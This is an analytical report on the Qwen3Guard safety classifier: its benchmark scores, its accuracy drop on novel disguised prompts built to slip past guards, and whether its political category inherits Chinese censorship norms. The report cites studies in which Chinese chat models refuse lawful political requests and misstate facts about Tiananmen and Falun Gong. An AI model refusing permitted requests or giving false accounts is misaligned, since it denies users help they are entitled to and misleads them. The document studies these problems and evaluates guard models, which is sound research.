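Two research groups have since built benchmarks specifically for Chinese. *CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 51,745 samples based on Chinese regulations. The samples come from social media posts and rewritten prompts from real services, with any English material machine-translated into Chinese. Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode came second to the researchers' own guard, whose F1 score of 89.8 was 15.9% higher in relative terms. That puts Qwen3Guard at about 77.4. The labels come from a vote among four Chinese language models, one of them from the Qwen family, so they may be slightly biased towards how Qwen3Guard classifies harm.

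Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven automated safety judges on four chat models' answers to 8,877 disguised Chinese prompts. No judge had both the highest recall and the lowest false positive rate. The study's policy is stricter than some others because it counts a faithful translation of harmful text as unsafe, on the grounds that the harmful meaning still reaches the user. A guard trained to treat translation as a neutral task would score lower on such answers, even if it understood Chinese well.

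### A steep fall on new prompts

The most worrying outside result comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten guards on 1,445 English prompts. Most came from public collections of attacks and ordinary conversations, and Young created another 145 for the study.

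Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard at 82.8% and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 at 81.0%. No other guard exceeded 63%. But Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, the largest drop among the nine guards in Young's comparison of the two groups.

Accuracy exaggerates some of these drops because the new group has a higher share of harmful prompts. The public group has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new group has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guard that let everything through would be right 38% of the time on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, although it would detect no harm in either group.

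Young also reports each guard's accuracy on all harmful prompts combined, which allows an estimate of recall for each group. The ranges below cover every possible number of correct verdicts on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
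| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, almost entirely because the mix of harmful and harmless prompts changed. It caught about the same small share of harmful prompts in both groups. The mix alone doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's fall, because the share of harmful prompts it caught also dropped, from nine in ten to about a third. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts, so chance can't explain a fall this large, but the guards' ranking on those prompts is uncertain.

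A small fall isn't necessarily a good sign either, because a guard that guessed at random would show no fall on average. Young singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for generalizing best, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it was only 56.2% accurate on the public prompts, and it misjudged a third of the harmless ones.

### What could explain the fall

Young suspects that some guards saw the public prompts, or very similar ones, during training. This is plausible for Qwen3Guard because one of the public collections dates from 2022 and 2023, long before the guard's release, and the Qwen team doesn't mention removing test items in its account of the training data. A model that had memorized the usual public attacks would do better on them than on unfamiliar prompts.

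*GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a small classifier, had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on a test it had not seen. Its developer built it to detect prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions), whereas the second test covers harmful behaviour in general. This mismatch may partly explain the zero.

Other evidence suggests that overlap doesn't always inflate scores by much. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a search of its model's training data that found 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts. Removing the 199 exact matches left the model's F1 score at 82.3, and even the strictest filter lowered it only to 80.9. No other model was tested, and the search couldn't detect translated copies, so Qwen3Guard could still be more affected.

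Qwen3Guard has also done well on tests it can't have memorized. On the same developers' private set of altered Russian requests, Qwen3Guard 8B caught 85% of the harmful requests and flagged 5% of the harmless ones, which gave it the best F1 score of the fifteen guards compared. It scored about 77 on the new Chinese test, close to its strict-mode average of 78.0 on the two older Chinese prompt tests. These tests are in other languages and measure different things, but a guard that relied mainly on memorization should have done worse on them.

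The new prompts were also harder. The public ones tend to state a harmful aim openly, whereas Young wrote most of the new ones to look legitimate. In the five hardest categories of new prompts, the guards' combined error rate was between 77% and 97%. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards prompts expected to get past the guards. Such prompts expose a weakness, since real users may also hide harmful aims, but the drop therefore reflects the prompts' difficulty as well as their novelty.

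Some of the labels are also debatable. One of Young's examples of a new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (deceiving people into giving up access or information), which many services would want to answer. Another 20 new prompts concern mental health crises or cases at the edge of policy, where guards could reasonably differ. Young reports an agreement of 0.89 between annotators, where 1 is perfect, but this shows only that the annotators applied the same standard.

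Qwen3Guard also has a middle grade, "Controversial", but Young's description of the software that read the verdicts mentions only "Safe" and "Unsafe" labels for this format. Qwen3Guard might give the middle grade to prompts that mix a harmful aim with a respectable purpose. If the software counted that grade as letting the prompt through, or couldn't read it, some correct warnings were scored as errors.

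Non-standard instructions are a weaker explanation for Qwen3Guard's result on the new prompts. Young wrote instructions for each guard and also tried seven styles, including some designed for other models. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. The new prompts make up a tenth of the test, so even if they caused all of that variation, accuracy on them would have changed by only about 10 points.

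Instructions may have had more effect on the ranking. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points between instruction styles. Young didn't include Llama Guard 3 8B in that experiment. It caught only 22% of all the harmful prompts, although it does much better on attack prompts in Alibaba AAIG's tests. If Young's instructions lowered some rivals' scores, Qwen3Guard's real lead over them is smaller than Young measured.

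The drop in Qwen3Guard's accuracy most likely comes from a combination of harder prompts and different labels, though contamination is possible but unproven. A better test of contamination would be to reword the public prompts without changing their meaning or difficulty. If Qwen3Guard's accuracy also dropped sharply on the reworded prompts, memorization would become the most likely explanation.

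## Whether the political category carries Chinese norms

A guard model can flag political content because it is false or because a government restricts the subject. Alibaba's definition of "Politically Sensitive Topics" is based on falsehood, but the category's name suggests restricted subjects. The difference matters to anyone running Qwen3Guard outside China because a guard that followed China's restrictions would block accurate statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square.

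### Two meanings of "politically sensitive"

Under the definition in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, content belongs in the category if it meets four conditions:

- Someone creates or spreads it deliberately.
- It concerns government actions, historical events or public figures.
- It is "demonstrably untrue".
- It could deceive the public or cause social harm.

This definition does not prohibit any subject. An accurate account of how Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is safe, while a deliberately false claim that nobody died is unsafe. A state that restricts the subject would block the accurate account and tolerate the denial.

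The template gives Qwen3Guard only the category's name, so what the model flags depends on its training labels. The technical report doesn't reproduce the labelling models' instructions. If those instructions included the full definition, the labels may follow it fairly well. If they included only the name, the labels depend on how the labelling models interpreted "politically sensitive", a phrase that in China commonly refers to subjects the state restricts.

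The definition is also hard to apply to prompts. The question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" makes no claim, so it can't be untrue. But Alibaba's general rule on prompts covers potentially harmful topics, so it could still apply to the question. A guard that flagged the question would be restricting a subject, regardless of the written definition.

Even a rule against falsehoods depends on who decides what is false. A labelling model trained on the Chinese government's version of events could follow Alibaba's definition closely and still mark accurate history as false.

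### Chinese law and Llama Guard's categories

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. According to the anoni.net community's news article *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Article 4 bans generating content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, among other content, and Article 2 exempts research and applications that don't serve the public in mainland China.

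Article 4 also bans false and harmful information, so Chinese law covers both meanings of "politically sensitive". The national standard for generative AI services groups the same prohibitions under violations of "core socialist values". The ban on incitement to subversion applies whether or not the content is true. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan, notes that older Chinese internet rules contain similar bans, which in the Chinese state's legal view cover discussion of Taiwan's sovereignty.

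Meta's Llama Guard has two categories for political falsehoods, both narrower than Alibaba's:

| Policy | Political content it covers | Must it be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, Politically Sensitive Topics | Government actions, historical events, public figures | Yes |
| China's Interim Measures, Article 4 | Inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, among others | No |
| Llama Guard, Elections | How elections work, including when, where and how to vote | Yes |
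| Llama Guard, Defamation | Claims likely to injure a living person's reputation | Yes |

As written, Alibaba's category is closer to Meta's two than to the Chinese rules, but it covers much that Meta's categories leave out. For example, an invented story about a famine, a border war or a dead leader fits Alibaba's definition but neither of Meta's.

Alibaba may still have had a practical reason to follow the Chinese rules. The anoni.net article found no provision in the Measures specifically about publishing model weights, so the law may not have required Qwen3Guard to enforce the Measures. But Chinese customers of Alibaba's hosted version have to comply with them if they serve the public. Training one model that suits these customers would be simpler than maintaining two. This is only a possible motive and doesn't show what the model does.

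### What PolST can show

Alibaba's political test set, PolST, ought to be the best evidence about this category, but Alibaba doesn't appear to have published it. PolST has 1,412 prompts, 862 of them labelled harmful, and 4,038 responses, exactly half of them labelled harmful. The technical report describes it as "in-house" and links to public copies of two other tests, one for reasoning traces and one for detection speed. The report includes no sample items or labelling rules for PolST, so nobody outside Alibaba can check whether content was labelled harmful for being false or for being restricted.

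The scores show only how much the guards disagree. Recall follows from the F1 score once precision (P) is known:

recall = F1 × P / (2P − F1)

The team doesn't report precision on PolST, but it can be bracketed. A guard that flagged prompts at random would have a precision of 862 / 1,412, or 61%. If Llama Guard 3 does no worse than that, its precision is between 61% and 100%. With its F1 score of 19.8, the two limits give:

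- 0.198 × 1.00 / (2.00 − 0.198) = 11.0%
- 0.198 × 0.61 / (1.22 − 0.198) = 11.8%

So Llama Guard 3 flagged about one in nine of the harmful prompts, or roughly 100 of 862. The same calculation for other guards gives:

| Guard | F1 on PolST prompts | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 88.6 | at least 80% |
| PolyGuard | 48.3 | 32–40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.8 | 11–12% |
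| WildGuard | 17.8 | about 10% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 5.7 | about 3% |

Qwen3Guard's score of 88.6 in strict mode is less impressive than it looks, because a guard that flagged every prompt would score 75.8. Strict mode separates harmful prompts from harmless ones to some extent, but it could still have flagged as many as 222 of the 550 harmless prompts, or 40%. If those harmless prompts are ordinary questions with no political content, a guard could do well by recognizing political subjects without judging whether anything was false.

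Difficulty with Chinese explains little of the gap, since Llama Guard 3 scores 70.3 and WildGuard 82.0 on a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest. Most of the gap must therefore come from something in PolST's content or labels.

One possible explanation is that PolST consists mainly of falsehoods that Llama Guard has no category for. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) partly supports this. It tested three generations of Llama Guard on 669,280 prompts asking for misinformation based on false claims. The first two generations typically flagged fewer than 10%. The third often flagged more than 30% to 50%, depending on the language, but still passed many. Llama Guard can evidently miss political falsehoods without any Chinese norms being involved.

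Alternatively, many of the harmful prompts may be accurate or neutral, and Alibaba labelled them harmful because of their subject. Llama Guard 3's rate on PolST is well below its rate on most of the misinformation prompts, which fits this explanation. WildGuard's low score also fits, since its training data covers misinformation. But the comparison is weak because the prompts in the two tests may be worded very differently.

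PolST could also contain the nicknames and deliberate misspellings that Chinese internet users use to get round censors. A guard built mainly for English would miss a malicious rumour written that way, while one trained on Chinese data might catch it. Any of the three explanations would produce a large gap in Qwen3Guard's favour, so the gap can't be used to choose between them. Even fifty published items with their labels would help more with that choice than any of the scores.

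### The Taiwan study

No English-language study appears to have tested Qwen3Guard directly on Tiananmen or Xinjiang, although Chinese-language tests may exist. The closest outside evidence is Chu and colleagues' April 2026 test from Taiwan. Its 665 prompts came mostly from real conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and from posts on the gossip board of PTT, a large Taiwanese online forum.

In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of about 532 harmless prompts (3.9%), and 18 of those 21 were about politics. Many were general discussions of public figures or related subjects, with no sign of harmful intent.

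Chu and colleagues don't report how much of the test was political, so it is unclear whether 18 political errors out of 21 is a lot. The political share could be high, because discussion on PTT's gossip board is often political. If half of the harmless prompts were political and the guard was equally likely to misjudge any of them, the chance of at least 18 of the 21 errors being political would be about 1 in 1,300. Unless most of the test was political, then, Qwen3Guard is more prone to false alarms on political subjects.

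The 18 political errors are still only 3.4% of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard 3 made 14 errors on the same prompts, but without a breakdown by subject it is impossible to tell whether those were less political.

Strict mode had about three times the false positive rate of loose mode, so roughly 14 of the 21 prompts must have been graded "controversial" and about 7 "unsafe". For a prompt on relations between Taiwan and China, "controversial" is arguably the right grade, since people on either side of the strait would judge it differently. But a Taiwanese operator has no reason to want Beijing's objections reflected in the grade.

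Chu and colleagues' main example is the role-play as Taiwan's president. The prompt names Tsai Ing-wen and asks for a diplomatic strategy for Taiwan and a statement on the war in Ukraine. Chu and colleagues attribute the flag to a broad sensitivity to politics, but Chinese norms could also explain it, because Beijing denies that Taiwan has a president.

Impersonation could explain it just as well, since many jailbreaks rely on role-play. An invented statement by a real politician could even count as false information about a public figure, which would put it within Alibaba's written definition. A guard that is cautious about wars and heads of state in general might flag it too. The category in the verdict would offer a clue, since "Jailbreak" would point to the role-play, but Chu and colleagues don't report it. Changing one part of the prompt at a time would be more informative:

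| Change to the prompt | What it would mean if the flag disappeared |
|---|---|
| Use France and its president instead of Taiwan and Tsai | The guard was reacting to Taiwan |
| Ask for an analysis of Taiwan's options, with no role-play | The guard was reacting to the impersonation |
| Ask for a statement on farming instead of the war | The guard was reacting to the war |
| Call Tsai "leader of the Taiwan region", Beijing's usual term | The guard was reacting to the title of president |

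### What Chinese chat models refuse

The evidence is much stronger for chat models than for guards. The chat model evidence is relevant to Qwen3Guard because it was built from Qwen chat models, which also labelled much of its data.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organizing a petition. The requests come in sets of three, with one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in a fictional place. Only the city names and the word for the government differ between the three versions. The table shows how often the models refused the requests in English.

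| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The activity was the same in all three versions, so general caution can't explain the Chinese models' results. In one example, Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user in a Chinese city to official channels.

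The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilize people in support of the government more often (53.7%) than requests that only expressed opposition to it (41.7%). Earlier research on censorship in China found a similar pattern, with officials tolerating a fair amount of criticism but suppressing posts that could bring crowds together.

The requests in this experiment contained no false claims, and a chat model's refusal isn't the same as a guard's grade. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals, including those from Qwen's service, so some refusals may not come from the model itself. They don't identify the cause of the pattern. When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and abroad shrank from about 62 points to about 20, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing outright.

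According to the anoni.net article, the research project SpeechMap found in May 2025 that open-weight Qwen3 models broadly censored topics critical of China, most thoroughly in Chinese but also in English. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI asked the newer Qwen3.8-27B 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and a language model judged 98 of the answers censored. Interpretic publishes a version of the model with the censorship removed, so it had a reason to want a high figure.

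Censorship in the labelling models could also affect a guard's labels. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 chat models often state falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and the Tiananmen protests. The researchers selected questions by sampling answers from Qwen3-32B, the model the Qwen team used as the teacher when it cleaned Qwen3Guard's labels. Such a model may well answer wrongly when it has to decide whether an accurate sentence about Tiananmen is "demonstrably untrue".

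Research on Qwen3 itself also provides some evidence. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature, meaning a recurring pattern in a model's internal activity, that the researchers link to alignment with the Chinese government. They found versions of it in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 and tested their effect on answers to 30 neutral questions about subjects such as Tibet and press freedom. Training Qwen3 as a guard may have weakened or removed the feature, but researchers could check for it because Qwen3Guard's weights are open.

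A guard may not inherit all of this. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests by how much each involved organizing other people, and Qwen3.8 Max matched the researchers' labels on every item they compared. A model that refuses to help with an activity can therefore still label it correctly, although this task required no judgement about truth or harm.

Chinese models differ in how readily they write criticism of China. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 harmless political claims and 50 accurate claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash carried out 96% of the requests based on harmless claims and 18% of those based on critical ones, and Kimi K3 carried out 88% and 24%. But GLM 5.2, also Chinese, carried out 99% and 92%. The study didn't include a Qwen model.

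### American tools flag Chinese politics too

A guard can flag Chinese politics more than other subjects without following Chinese norms. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that does much the same job as a guard model, to check 3,121 Wikipedia pages sorted into 52 subject categories. One category, "Chinese Sensitive Topics", was based on 20 topics that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web.

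OpenAI's tool flagged 5.2% of the pages in that category, more than in any other and about twice its overall rate of 2.4%. It flagged them most often for violence. Pages on peasant rebellions and the one-child policy describe real violence, and the tool tends to flag violent events even in encyclopedia articles. A guard trained in the United States can therefore look biased against Chinese subjects simply because pages on Chinese history describe violent events.

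The size of the difference is more telling. DeepSeek's chat model refused to repeat 30.9% of the pages on Chinese sensitive topics, about twelve times its overall rate. Violent historical content could plausibly double the refusal rate but is unlikely to multiply it by twelve. Chu and colleagues' results don't allow the same calculation for Qwen3Guard because they don't include the number of harmless political prompts in the test.

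The US chat models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also refused 22.9% of requests set in China and none set abroad. Some of these refusals may reflect concern for users, since organizing a petition is more dangerous in China than in Canada. Any test of Qwen3Guard should therefore include a non-Chinese guard for comparison.

### Two categories in YuFeng-XGuard

Alibaba's second guard family has no general category for political falsehoods, but two of its categories could cover ordinary political activity. According to *YuFeng-XGuard*, "Social Disruption" covers inciting riots, "illegal assemblies" and other activities meant to severely disrupt public order. "Extremist Ideological Trends" covers spreading radical ideologies that advocate violence, hatred or "the overthrow of established systems".

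Both are ordinary concerns in moderation, and a Western developer might have written something similar. Many countries ban incitement to riot and calls for armed revolution. But neither description requires violence. Local law decides which assemblies are illegal, and Chinese authorities rarely permit protests against the government. Read literally, the category could cover a call for a peaceful march in Shanghai as incitement to an illegal assembly, while the same call for a march in Toronto would usually be harmless.

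An essay arguing that China should replace one-party rule with competitive elections is neither violent nor hateful, but it proposes replacing an established system. The wording about replacing an established system is much closer to Article 4 of the Interim Measures than anything in Qwen3Guard's definition is. The wording also refers to assemblies, the kind of activity that Chinese chat models were most likely to refuse in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

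YuFeng-XGuard's labels could also carry Chinese norms, because large models such as Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 labelled and checked its training data. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* describes censorship-like behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 that passes to models distilled from it. The effect may be weaker in YuFeng-XGuard, which learned labels and explanations instead of R1's answers to political questions.

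Operators of the 8B model can add a rule that limits "Social Disruption" to violent acts, but they should test it on peaceful and violent examples first because the model has trouble with changed definitions.

### How strong is the case for inherited norms?

Qwen3Guard probably applies Chinese political norms to some extent, but nobody has shown it directly. The best argument is that the team relied throughout on Qwen models, which avoid or misstate certain Chinese subjects. It would be surprising if none of this affected the political category, given its name. The Taiwanese errors fit this explanation.

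There are also reasons to doubt that the category carries Chinese norms. Its written definition is about falsehood, which is reasonable to moderate. Llama Guard's low score on PolST could come from its narrower categories. The Taiwanese evidence consists of 18 prompts, and the one published example can be explained without assuming Chinese norms. Some of the labels came from people or from existing safety data sets, so the guard may have learned a more neutral standard than the chat models did.

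Operators whose users are interested in Chinese affairs can take precautions before anyone proves that the category carries Chinese norms. Loose mode should reduce false alarms. Ignoring verdicts that name only "Politically Sensitive Topics" would too, but the operator would also miss real political disinformation. Neither step is certain to remove the problem, because the guard might file a call for a peaceful protest under "Non-violent Illegal Acts" instead. Developers who use the guard as a training reward have more reason to be careful, because a chat model could learn to avoid the same topics.

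### A test that could settle it

Since the weights are open, any researcher with a suitable graphics card could test this directly. The test needs true and false statements that are identical except for the country. For example:

- **True:** "The government of [country] has jailed people for criticizing it."
- **False:** "The government of [country] has never jailed anyone for criticizing it."

The first statement is true of China, Egypt and Iran, and the second is false of all three, so the researcher has to change only the name. The false statements should flatter the government, because a guard that followed the Chinese government's version of events would then treat them differently from other falsehoods. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

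| What the guard has learned | China, true | China, false | Elsewhere, true | Elsewhere, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's written definition | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Caution about all politics | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| The Chinese government's version of events | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| A ban on sensitive Chinese subjects | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |

The test would compare flag rates, so it needs many statements. A researcher would need about 140 statements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flag rate from 5% to 15%. The statements should cover several subjects, including protests, detention, censorship and minority rights. Claims about whether Taiwan is a country don't belong in the test, because people disagree about them for reasons other than fact.

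Each statement should appear both as a prompt and as a response. The researcher could write the prompt as a request for a social media post making the claim, as Quelle and colleagues did, and present the response as a chat model's answer to a neutral question. The test should also include plain questions, such as whether a government has jailed its critics. These contain no claim, so a guard that flags the question about China but not the same question about Egypt is restricting a subject.

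The researcher should test each statement in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and record the grade and category each time. The researcher should also run the same statements through Llama Guard. If Llama Guard also flags the statements about China more often, Chinese training can't be the whole explanation.

A positive result would not show where the norms came from. To find out, the researcher could give Alibaba's full definition to the original Qwen3-8B and have it grade the same statements. If it showed the same pattern, the norms probably came from the base model, but if only the guard showed it, the training labels would be the more likely source.
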